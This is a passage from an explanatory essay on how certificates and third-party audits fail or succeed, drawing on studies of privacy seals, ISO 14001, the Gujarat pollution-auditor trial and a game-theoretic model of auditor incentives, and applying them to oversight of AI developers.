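The last row is the most troubling because a certificate there makes it less likely that a developer is compliant. Certifiers are no more lenient than before, and they still refuse non-compliant applicants far more often than compliant ones. But non-compliant developers are so much more likely to apply that they are overrepresented among certificate holders. Edelman uses Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to show that in general a certificate raises a rational person's trust only if trustworthy companies are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones.

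Publishing refusals would give customers the most informative part of the result, but it would be unfair to some developers. In the first calculation, a third of the refused applicants complied with the standard. A developer that feared public embarrassment might also not apply, which would leave customers knowing less about it. A regulator could reduce both problems by publishing a refusal, with the reasons, only after any appeal had failed. Article 44 already entitles providers to an appeal and to reasons, so the EU would need to add only the publication.

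### When a missing certificate attracts attention

If nearly every competitor has a certificate, customers may ask why Calder doesn't. Economists have an argument, known as *unravelling*, for why this pressure could force almost every company to reveal its quality.

Suppose four developers sell similar software to a hospital. If the hospital knew how safe each product was, it would pay $90,000, $70,000, $50,000 and $30,000 for them. It can't tell them apart, so it offers each developer the average, $60,000. The safest developer can do better by getting a certificate that proves its quality. The hospital then knows that the other three products are worth $50,000 on average and lowers its offer to that. Now the second developer gains by proving that its product is worth $70,000. The offer to the last two falls to $40,000, so the third developer proves its quality as well. Only the worst developer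 goes without a certificate, which lets the hospital infer that its product is the least safe.

The argument fails if certification is expensive. If a certificate costs $15,000, the first two developers still gain by getting one, but the third would pay $15,000 to raise its price by only $10,000. So it doesn't get one, and the hospital can't distinguish it from the worst developer.

Another problem is that a pass-or-fail certificate doesn't show how safe a developer is, even if the developer reveals its result. If a weak developer can obtain the same certificate as a strong one, customers can no longer identify the weakest developers by their silence. Customers must also know that the certificate exists, notice when it is missing and care about what it covers.

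Many leading AI companies hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, so business customers might question a comparable company that lacks one. The company could end those questions by building a management system and getting it certified, but that would not establish whether its models were safe.

### Websites with a privacy seal

The best evidence that certificates can mislead comes from Edelman's study of about half a million popular websites, some of which held TRUSTe's privacy seal. Edelman judged the sites' trustworthiness using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software automatically visited websites, entered a different email address in each site's sign-up form, and counted the junk mail that arrived. The software also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned them for spyware.

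Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without one. The gap remained when Edelman compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, and when he controlled for popularity, so it was not just a result of TRUSTe certifying more complicated sites, which have more ways to fail. By Edelman's condition, the seal was a bad sign, because about 0.38% of untrustworthy sites held it, compared with 0.17% of trustworthy ones.

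Edelman also found signs that the problem grew worse over time. None of the 28 sites that TRUSTe had certified by January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 sites in January 2006. But he had no record of how the sites behaved in earlier years, so he had to assume that sites found untrustworthy later had always been so.

One explanation is that TRUSTe relied mainly on sites' self-descriptions and user complaints. It had revoked only two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. An untrustworthy site with much to gain from a seal therefore risked little by applying.

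TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of these findings. It said that its process was rigorous, that on average 12% of applicants did not earn certification, and that every certified site had first needed to change its policies, its practices or the site itself.

Both accounts could be accurate. The invented certifiers above also refuse 12% of applicants, yet their certificates are still not very informative, so a refusal rate doesn't show that a seal is informative. If TRUSTe's changes were substantial, they may have improved many sites that remained worse than average. SiteAdvisor also measured behaviour that TRUSTe's rules did not restrict, such as sending hundreds of emails a week. The seal was not false in that respect, but it covered less than many users probably assumed.

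Edelman disclosed that he sat on the advisory board of SiteAdvisor, a company that sells warnings about websites and so benefits if people distrust seals. But the tests were automated and covered both certified and uncertified sites, so this interest seems unlikely to have produced the gap.

BBBOnLine, a rival seal run by the Better Business Bureau, did better. It examined applicants more closely, and only 3 of its 287 certified sites in the data (about 1%) were untrustworthy. This fits the idea that stricter checks produce a more informative certificate, but three sites are too few to prove it. When Edelman looked only at complex sites, the estimate had the opposite sign, although neither result was statistically significant. The stricter process was also slow, and BBBOnLine later stopped accepting new applicants.

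### ISO 14001 and clean-air rules

Potoski and Prakash reached a more favourable conclusion about ISO 14001. They studied 3,709 industrial facilities in the United States, 151 of which had been certified by 2001, and counted how many months in 2000 and 2001 regulators listed each facility as breaking clean-air rules. Neither the facilities nor their certifiers therefore decided who had complied.

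Companies choose whether to seek certification, so simply comparing certified and uncertified facilities could be misleading. Potoski and Prakash therefore estimated how likely each facility was to become certified, based on facts such as its size, past violations and number of inspections, and used this estimate to separate the effect of certification from the kind of facility that seeks it. They found that certification reduced the share of time a facility spent breaking the rules by about seven percentage points, or 25 days a year.

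The simple comparison showed a much smaller difference. Certified facilities broke the rules 11.4% of the time and uncertified ones 12.5%, a gap of about four days a year.

A government deciding whether to encourage certification would want to know how much it improves a facility, and 25 days is a large improvement. A neighbour who sees an ISO 14001 flag outside a factory wants to know whether that factory is cleaner than the one down the road. The four-day gap is more relevant to the neighbour, and it makes the flag a weak signal even if the programme works well.

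The estimate of 25 days is also less certain than the raw gap. It depends partly on assuming that a facility's level of emissions affected its compliance only by making certification more or less attractive. Potoski and Prakash also had no data on other voluntary programmes the facilities may have joined, and they don't claim that ISO 14001 would work as well if the law were weaker.

Other researchers have found that much depends on whether companies put the standard into practice. *Substantive versus Symbolic Implementation of ISO 14001*, a study of Greek companies, explains that companies often adopt the standard symbolically, with little connection to how they run the business. Research on individual facilities found that certified facilities overall had no better environmental performance than uncertified ones, but those that had implemented the standard thoroughly performed better. All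 the certified facilities held the same certificate, so an outsider could not have used it to identify the thorough ones.

Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, studied certified companies in China and found that they chose how fully to comply, depending partly on whether customers monitored them and were likely to punish failures. If the same is true of AI developers, a certificate works best for customers who still check for themselves and so rely on it least.

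### A certified factory and a compliance start-up

In September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi killed more than 250 workers. About three weeks earlier, the Italian certifier RINA had certified the factory to SA8000, a standard on working conditions that includes health and safety. Barred windows and locked exits trapped many of the workers. A Pakistani court convicted two men of arson in 2020, so an assessor could not have been expected to predict how the fire began. But an assessor can check whether people can get out of a building. Even a correct check has limits, since a manager can unlock a door for a visitor and lock it again the next day.

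A recent case in software concerns Delve, an American start-up that sells AI tools to help companies prepare for security assessments such as SOC 2. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve had raised $32 million at a $300 million valuation and promised compliance in days instead of months. In *Delve*, an anonymous whistleblower called DeepDelver accused the company of selling "fake compliance as a service" and published what were described as leaked client reports.

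According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the whistleblower alleged that the auditors' conclusions were generated before the review periods had ended. Reports also allegedly rated safeguards, such as reviews of who had access to data, as effective despite missing evidence. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, a less authoritative account, states that 493 of 494 reports were nearly identical and contained the same typing error. It adds that the start-up investor Y Combinator cut ties with Delve and that a class action followed.

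Delve denies the claims. It says that it does not issue compliance reports and that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions. It also denies supplying pre-filled evidence and describes the material as standard templates. WeMoral reports that Delve's chief executive called the source a hacker, not a whistleblower.

The reply about templates could explain why many reports share the same wording and even the same typing error, but not why conclusions were written before the review ended, if that allegation is true. The point about independent auditors matters for deciding who was at fault, but it would do little to help a customer who had relied on a worthless report.

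Whatever the truth about Delve, the case shows how secrecy can hide repeated wording across reports. A customer who reads one SOC 2 report can't tell that a phrase in it also appears in hundreds of others, but someone with all 494 can find the repetition in minutes. In this case the reports were brought together by a leak, but an accreditation body or regulator that routinely collected reports could make the same comparison.

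### What an outsider needs to know

Edelman's condition sets a minimum for a useful certificate, but nobody has the data to check whether AI certificates meet it. Edelman had SiteAdvisor's tests, and Potoski and Prakash had the government's compliance records. No similar independent record exists of which AI developers follow their own safety rules, so the 95% and 60% in the calculation above are guesses.

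A regulator could start to replace them by having a second, more thorough assessor examine a random sample of certified developers. If 14% of certificate holders were non-compliant, a sample of 50 would usually include between 3 and 11 of them. Finding 20 would suggest the certificate was nearly worthless, while finding none would be encouraging. The check would also have to cover the conduct that worries people, such as Calder's internal use of an untested model.

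A certificate can leave customers worse off if they rely on it instead of checking for themselves. Suppose a hospital's own review would catch half of all non-compliant developers and never reject a compliant one. If the hospital ignored certificates and reviewed everyone, about 11% of the developers it accepted would be non-compliant. If it accepted any developer with a certificate and skipped the review, the figure would be 14%. Using both would lower it to about 7%, if the hospital reviewed certified developers as carefully as the rest.

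## How payment and selection change what assessors find

Customers would learn more from certificates if certifiers caught more of the companies that break the rules. Certifiers may miss unsafe conduct because certification is a poor way to look for it, in which case a government should rely on auditors instead. Or they may miss it because the companies they assess choose and pay them. In that case, auditors chosen and paid the same way would do no better, and changing who pays might help both.

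An assessor has to find unsafe conduct and then report it. Suppose an assessor at Calder would find 80% of serious problems but report only half of those. Its detection rate, counting only the problems it reports, would be 40%. Better tests would raise only the share of problems it finds, while payment and selection can affect both that share and the share of findings it reports.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

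An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when the assessed company no longer chooses or pays the assessor. Since 1996, the state has required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor measures pollution in three seasons and sends a report to the plant and the regulator. A firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports.

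The price of an audit suggests that the rules did not work. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) infer from this gap that auditors often did not take all the measurements they reported.

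The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year trial that covered 473 plants. They chose about half at random for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. These visits were called *backchecks*.
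- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

The researchers also had some plants under the old system backchecked without warning the auditors. Auditors under that system reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the backchecks found 59% above it. The false readings clustered where they would attract little attention.

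| Particulate readings just below the limit (75–100% of it) | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| According to backchecks | 19% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new system cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

The plants then cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary), mostly by reducing water pollution. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limits barely changed. The average fall depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and it shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if their readings are capped.

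Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new one. They had the same skills and measured the same pollutants in both, so an inability to detect pollution did not cause the old system's failures.

Higher pay alone probably does not explain the change. Duflo and colleagues estimate that honest measurement cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per plant, while average pay rose by only 21,000. An auditor could have kept the extra money and continued to invent readings. The trial was too small to test each part of the system separately, but reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. That suggests paying for accuracy had its own effect, although its timing was not random.

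The trial is relevant to certifiers because the Gujarat auditors did similar work, and being called auditors did not make them any better at revealing violations. They checked plants against fixed limits and reported in a fixed format. Companies that seek ISO 14001 certificates also choose and pay their assessors.

The Gujarat trial differs from AI assessment in two important ways. A second laboratory can repeat a pollution reading within days, but Calder might update its model before anyone could repeat a safety test, so it would have to keep a copy of the version the auditor tested. Gujarat's regulator also had a record of acting on violations. In the year before the trial, it cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the plants. Plants would have had less reason to fear an honest report if they had expected nobody to act on it.

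Better payment would not widen an assessor's scope either, so Calder's certifier would still have no reason to examine the untested model that Calder's engineers used internally.

### Who inspects, and who pays for the visit

In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2021), a summary of their 2016 article, Hugill, Short and Toffel describe nearly 17,000 audits of whether suppliers followed codes of conduct. Auditors found fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also found fewer when someone on the team had visited the supplier before, when the team had less experience or training, and when every member was a man.

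These findings are harder to interpret than those from Gujarat, because fewer recorded violations could mean a better factory or a worse audit. A supplier may have fixed its problems after the first visit, and one that volunteers to pay may have fewer violations to begin with. In Gujarat, random assignment and backchecks ruled out most such explanations.

Even so, the results suggest that a good assessor needs more than independence from the client. A clearinghouse that sent Calder an inexperienced team would solve the payment problem but might still miss a dangerous model. The result on repeat visits is also a concern for frontier AI audits, because under plans for the most thorough ones, auditors would follow a developer for years. The auditors would learn where to look, but they might also grow too comfortable with the people they assess. Changing some of the team each year could reduce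 that risk while keeping some of the team's knowledge. Gujarat's three-year limit on audit firms suggests that rotation achieves little if the client picks each replacement.

### The dam at Brumadinho

In January 2019, a dam holding waste from a mine owned by Vale collapsed near Brumadinho, Brazil, killing 272 people, including two unborn babies. Four months earlier, a Brazilian subsidiary of the German certifier TÜV SÜD had certified that the dam was stable, according to *Criminal trial opens in Brazil against Vale and TÜV Süd employees* (2026) by ECCHR, a human-rights organisation. ECCHR says there were documented signs of structural problems at the time. TÜV SÜD is a separate company from TÜV Rheinland, the certifier in the breast-implant case.

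*TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse*, from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, describes the claim that TÜV SÜD's assessors should have refused to declare the dam stable, but used new and faulty calculation methods to declare it safe. This is a more serious allegation than failing to look for problems. If it is true, a surprise visit or a larger sample would have made little difference, because the assessors already had the warning. The failure would have been in reporting, where an assessor's wish to keep a client can do the most harm. It is for the courts to decide whether TÜV SÜD's staff had that motive.

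None of the main cases appears to have reached a verdict by early December 2026. In Brazil, criminal hearings began on 23 February with 17 defendants and are due to continue into 2027 (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Brazil*, 2026). On 16 June, the Superior Court of Justice unanimously rejected two appeals by four of the defendants, which allowed the case to continue (Carneiro, *Tragédia de Brumadinho*, 2026).

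In Germany, about 1,400 claimants are seeking roughly €600 million from TÜV SÜD over the Brumadinho dam collapse, according to their lawyers (Pogust Goodhead, *Brumadinho case advances in Germany as court hearing scheduled for May*, 2026). After a three-day hearing in Munich in May, the lawyers said that technical experts and witnesses would give evidence (Pogust Goodhead, *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich*, 2026). On 1 December, Nascimento (2026) reported in *Engenheiros que atestaram estabilidade de barragem da Vale em Brumadinho serão ouvidos* that the engineers who attested to the dam's stability would be heard in Munich. Munich prosecutors are running a separate criminal investigation, which they expect to finish by early 2027. TÜV SÜD has expressed condolences but has not accepted responsibility.

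Nearly eight years have passed since the collapse, so a certifier deciding whether to disappoint a client may give little weight to a judgment that could come a decade later.

### A model of auditors and AI companies

Bova and colleagues use a mathematical model to ask how a government could pay auditors to look harder. The model has one government, 50 auditors and 50 AI companies, and events happen in this order:

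1. The government sets a rule for paying auditors.
2. Each auditor chooses to be high-quality or low-quality. A high-quality auditor invests in better tools and staff and reveals an unsafe company 60% of the time. A low-quality auditor never does.
3. Each company sees how good its auditor is and decides whether to develop AI safely.
4. Companies race in pairs to bring a new AI capability to market. Unsafe companies are faster but risk a disaster that wipes out their gains.
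5. Auditors slow down any unsafe companies they catch, and the government pays the auditors according to its rule.

A company can follow one of three strategies. It can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when it sees that its auditor is high-quality.

The table gives the companies' payoffs. *B* is the value of winning the race, *W* is the time it takes to develop the technology safely, and *c* is the cost of safety. An unsafe company works *s* times as fast as a safe one and has a probability *p* of avoiding disaster. The detection rate is *d*, and a company that is caught slows to a fraction *φ* of the safe speed. The numbers use the values *B/W* = 100, *c* = 1, *s* = 1.5, *p* = 0.4 and *φ* = 0.5, from one of the paper's examples.

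| Company | Rival | Company's payoff | Low-quality auditor (*d* = 0) | High-quality auditor (*d* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | *B*/2*W* − *c* | 49 | 49 |
| Safe | Unsafe | [*d*/(1 + *φ*)] × *B/W* − *c* | −1 | 39 |
| Unsafe | Safe | [*p*(1 − *d*)*s* + *dφ*/(1 + *φ*)] × *B/W* | 60 | 44 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | [*p*(1 − *d*²)*s* + *d*²*φ*/(1 + *φ*)] × *B*/2*W* | 30 | 25 |

The third formula includes the speed advantage *s*. The paper's printed table omits it, but the thresholds in the paper's text require it. Without *s*, 60 and 44 would become 40 and 36, and a high-quality auditor would still make safety the better choice.

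Under a low-quality auditor, a company does better by being unsafe whatever its rival does. Its payoff is 60 instead of 49 if the rival is safe, and 30 instead of −1 if the rival is unsafe. Yet both companies would be better off if both were safe, with 49 each instead of 30. Under a high-quality auditor, a company does better by being safe, with a payoff of 49 instead of 44 if the rival is safe, and 39 instead of 25 if it isn't.

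Bova and colleagues use the term *dilemma zone* for the conditions in which companies choose to be unsafe although society would prefer them to be safe. With no detection, the zone covers values of *p* between 1/(3*s*) and 1/*s*. If unsafe companies are 1.5 times as fast, the risk of disaster (1 − *p*) in this zone is between about 33% and 78%. At lower risks, the benefits of speed outweigh the danger in the model, so an auditor who slows companies down does more harm than good.

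### Why paying only for catches fails

In the model, a high-quality auditor loses 1 unit for each company it audits, while a low-quality auditor breaks even. Auditors would still choose low quality if the government paid them a flat 1.2, because they would then earn 1.2 from low-quality auditing and only 0.2 from high-quality auditing.

One alternative is to pay auditors only when they catch an unsafe company. Bova and colleagues call this an *adversarial incentive* in their published paper and a "bounty" in their preprint. The other option is a *vigilant incentive*, where the government pays every auditor but takes the money back from any that misses an unsafe company. The table shows what an auditor earns under each rule when the payment is 1.2.

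| Payment rule | What companies do | High-quality auditor earns | Low-quality auditor earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only for catches | Always safe | −1 | 0 |
| Only for catches | Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 |
| Only for catches | Safe only under a high-quality auditor | −1 | 0 |
| Withdrawn for missed cases | Always safe | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Withdrawn for missed cases | Always unsafe | −0.57 | 0 |
| Withdrawn for missed cases | Safe only under a high-quality auditor | 0.2 | 0 |

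The third row shows why bounties fail. Companies behave safely when a good auditor is watching, so the good auditor catches nobody and earns −1. The low-quality auditor has unsafe clients but can't catch them, so it earns 0. Auditors therefore stop investing in detection, and companies behave unsafely again. Even a bounty large enough to cover the cost of good auditing wouldn't help, because an auditor who deters every company never collects it.

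The last row shows how a vigilant incentive solves this problem. The good auditor's clients are safe, so it keeps the payment and earns 0.2. The low-quality auditor missed unsafe clients, so it loses the payment and earns 0.

The vigilant rule favours good auditors only in that row, where companies change their behaviour in response to the auditor's quality. If companies are safe regardless, low-quality auditors earn more, though this matters less because no company is misbehaving. If companies are unsafe regardless, a good auditor catches both companies in a race only 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), so it usually loses the payment.

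Mixing payment rules can undo the benefit. Bova and colleagues found that high-quality auditing broke down if only 20% of the incentive was a bounty. They also warn that bounties could tempt auditors to exaggerate or invent violations. Gujarat's second-year payments avoided that temptation by rewarding accuracy, so an auditor could earn as much for correctly reporting a clean plant as for correctly reporting a dirty one.

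### When a standard helps the weaker auditors

The model gives a formula for how large a vigilant incentive must be. Write *g* for the payment, *r_h* and *r_l* for what high-quality and low-quality auditors earn without it, and *p_l* for the low-quality auditor's detection rate. If companies are safe only under high-quality auditors, a high-quality auditor earns *r_h* + *g*. A low-quality one earns *r_l* + *g* × *p_l*², because it keeps the payment only if it catches both companies in the race. High quality pays better when

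*g* > (*r_l* − *r_h*) / (1 − *p_l*²).

With the paper's values, the right-hand side is (0 − (−1)) / (1 − 0), or 1, so a payment of 1.2 is enough.

We can use this formula to test the suggestion that standards and certificates make deviations easier to detect. Suppose a new standard requires such clear records that even a low-quality auditor catches half of all unsafe companies. The required payment rises to 1 / (1 − 0.25), or about 1.33, so 1.2 is no longer enough. The low-quality auditor now earns 1.2 × 0.25 = 0.3, compared with 0.2 for the high-quality one. Helping low-quality auditors can therefore make high-quality ones harder to sustain. Bova and colleagues do not report this result for standards; it is a calculation from their formula. They do find more generally that vigilant incentives work less well as low-quality auditors get better at detection.

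The calculation holds only if companies still act unsafely under low-quality auditors, and in the example above they would not. With a detection rate of 0.5, the payoff formulas give a company 49 for being safe and about 47 for being unsafe if its rival is safe. If its rival is unsafe, the company gets about 32 for being safe and 27 for being unsafe. The standard would make cheap auditing good enough to deter unsafe behavior, so the government would not need to pay for better auditing.

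The problem returns if companies are more tempted to cut corners. Suppose unsafe companies are twice as fast instead of 1.5 times as fast, and a high-quality auditor catches 70% of them.

| Company's payoff when unsafe companies are twice as fast | Low-quality auditor (*d* = 0.5) | High-quality auditor (*d* = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, if the rival is safe | 49 | 49 |
| Unsafe, if the rival is safe | 57 | 47 |
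| Safe, if the rival is unsafe | 32 | 46 |
| Unsafe, if the rival is unsafe | 34 | 29 |

Companies are now unsafe under the low-quality auditor and safe under the high-quality one, so the higher payment of 1.33 is necessary. A standard's effect therefore depends on whether it improves cheap audits enough to deter companies from being unsafe, or only enough to let weak auditors keep their payments.

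A standard could also make good auditing cheaper, for example by supplying tests that auditors would otherwise develop themselves. If it cut the high-quality auditor's loss from 1 to 0.5 and raised the low-quality detection rate to 0.5, the required payment would fall to about 0.67. A committee that wants to support good auditors should therefore consider the cost of difficult tests as well as records that anyone can check.

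### What the model leaves out

A vigilant incentive requires the government to discover the cases that auditors miss, and the formula assumes that it discovers all of them. If it discovers only a fraction *m* of them, a low-quality auditor that cannot detect anything still keeps 1.2 × (1 − *m*) on average. High-quality auditing then pays better only if *m* is more than five-sixths. The payment must exceed 2 if the government discovers half of the missed cases, and 5 if it discovers one in five.

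A government that could find five-sixths of missed cases by itself might not need the auditors. However, some evidence of a miss emerges later without much effort by the government, through a public accident, a whistleblower or a leaked log, for example. The government can then judge whether an auditor should have seen the problem, which is easier than finding it in advance. This works less well for a danger that stays hidden or a disaster so severe that withdrawing a payment would make little difference.

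Fines for negligent auditors could replace some of the payment. In the model, a large enough penalty eliminates low-quality auditing except where risks are very low. Bova and colleagues caution that high-quality auditors would also leave if they faced a substantial risk of being fined for honest mistakes.

In the model, companies can see how good an auditor is but the government cannot. That may be realistic for a developer that watches the auditor at work, but Calder might also mistake a poor auditor for a good one and behave safely as a result. More importantly, the model matches companies with auditors instead of letting them shop for a lenient one, and it leaves out bribery and collusion. It therefore omits much of what went wrong in Gujarat, so a vigilant incentive might need to be combined with control over who appoints the auditor.

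When Bova and colleagues cut the number of AI companies from 50 to 10, high-quality auditing became less common in the dilemma zone and the incentive did less to reduce unsafe behaviour. The smaller market is closer to the frontier, where only a few companies develop the most capable models.

The basic model counts only the harm that a disaster does to the company that causes it. When the researchers added large harms to other people, auditing became much more valuable and excessive regulation became a smaller concern. At the same detection rate, a government that audited companies directly reduced risk more than private auditors did, but it also slowed companies down where speed was preferable in the model. This comparison assumes that a government could recruit people as skilled as the private auditors, which may be difficult.

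### Four ways to change who chooses and who pays

Several proposals would give assessors a stronger reason to find unsafe conduct. They differ in who chooses the assessor and who loses money if the assessor misses something.

| Proposal | Who chooses the assessor | Who bears a cost for a missed danger |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory market | The developer, from licensed private regulators | The private regulator, if it loses its licence |
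| Mandatory insurance | Mainly the insurer | The insurer, up to the limit of the policy |
| Clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Nobody, unless it also checks the evaluators' work |
| Auditor of auditors | Whoever chose before | The auditor, if it loses its accreditation |

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose *regulatory markets*, in which governments require AI companies to buy the services of licensed private regulators. As Bova and colleagues describe the plan, the government sets targets for the companies, and a private regulator whose clients miss them may not have its licence renewed. Competition among the regulators could lead them to invent cheaper and better methods of detection.

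The main objection to licensed private regulators is that they might compete by being lenient, since the developer is still the customer. Licence renewal is meant to prevent this, but it is a weak check on rare disasters. If a careful regulator has ten clients, each with a 1% chance of a serious accident per year, it has about a 61% chance of a clean record after five years. A careless regulator with ten clients at 3% each still has about a 22% chance. The government would have to judge these regulators by smaller failures, which might not predict the large ones.

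Mandatory insurance, which the Institute for Law and AI has examined, would make someone other than the developer pay for harm. If an insurer had to cover the damage when a criminal used Calder's model to attack a hospital, it would have a reason to inspect Calder before selling it a policy, and it could charge more if the inspection went badly. Calder's certifier has no comparable stake in whether the hospital is safe.

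But an insurer has no financial reason to prevent losses above its policy limit. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year that Calder's model will cause $100 billion of damage, and the policy covers $1 billion. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the insurer's share is only $1 million. It would refuse to pay $2 million for an annual audit that removed the danger completely, although the audit would save society fifty times its cost. Insurance is therefore better suited to frequent, moderate harms than to catastrophes. Insurers also have few past claims from which to estimate the risk of either.

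A clearinghouse like the one the Federation of American Scientists proposed would assign evaluators to AI developers and fund the evaluators' work. This is the closest of the four to the system in Gujarat, where a central fund paid auditors whom the plants had not chosen. It goes further than California's SB 813, which forbids fees that depend on an audit's result but lets the developer choose the auditor. The clearinghouse could also pay for computing time, so that an evaluator like METR would not need free credits from the company it is evaluating.

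Few people can evaluate frontier models, and many of them have worked for the developers or hope to. The Gujarat trial, by contrast, had more certified volunteer auditors than it needed, and their tests followed set procedures. A clearinghouse for AI might have only two or three suitable teams for a given job, so choosing among them at random would make little difference. It would also have to judge which teams were competent, and developers could try to influence that judgement instead. Duflo and colleagues argue that random assignment is not enough without adequate pay and independent checks, so a clearinghouse that only matched evaluators with developers would leave out much of what may have made the trial work.

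Brundage and colleagues recommend an auditor of auditors, which could supply those checks by repeating some of an auditor's work and revoking accreditation for serious failures. A vigilant incentive depends on someone discovering the cases that auditors miss, and this body could discover some of them. Accreditation bodies already do part of this job for certifiers, but a backcheck is a more direct test because a second assessor examines the same company and may find something the first missed.

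Such a body would need the same scarce expertise as the auditors it supervised, and access to the same secrets. It would also have few cases to learn from. If five frontier developers each had one audit a year, checking 20% of the audits would mean repeating one a year, and a careless auditor with one client would wait five years on average for a check. The supervisor could instead repeat one or two important tests from every audit. That would cost less than repeating whole audits, and every auditor would expect some of its work to be checked, but the supervisor could miss a failure in the parts it didn't repeat.
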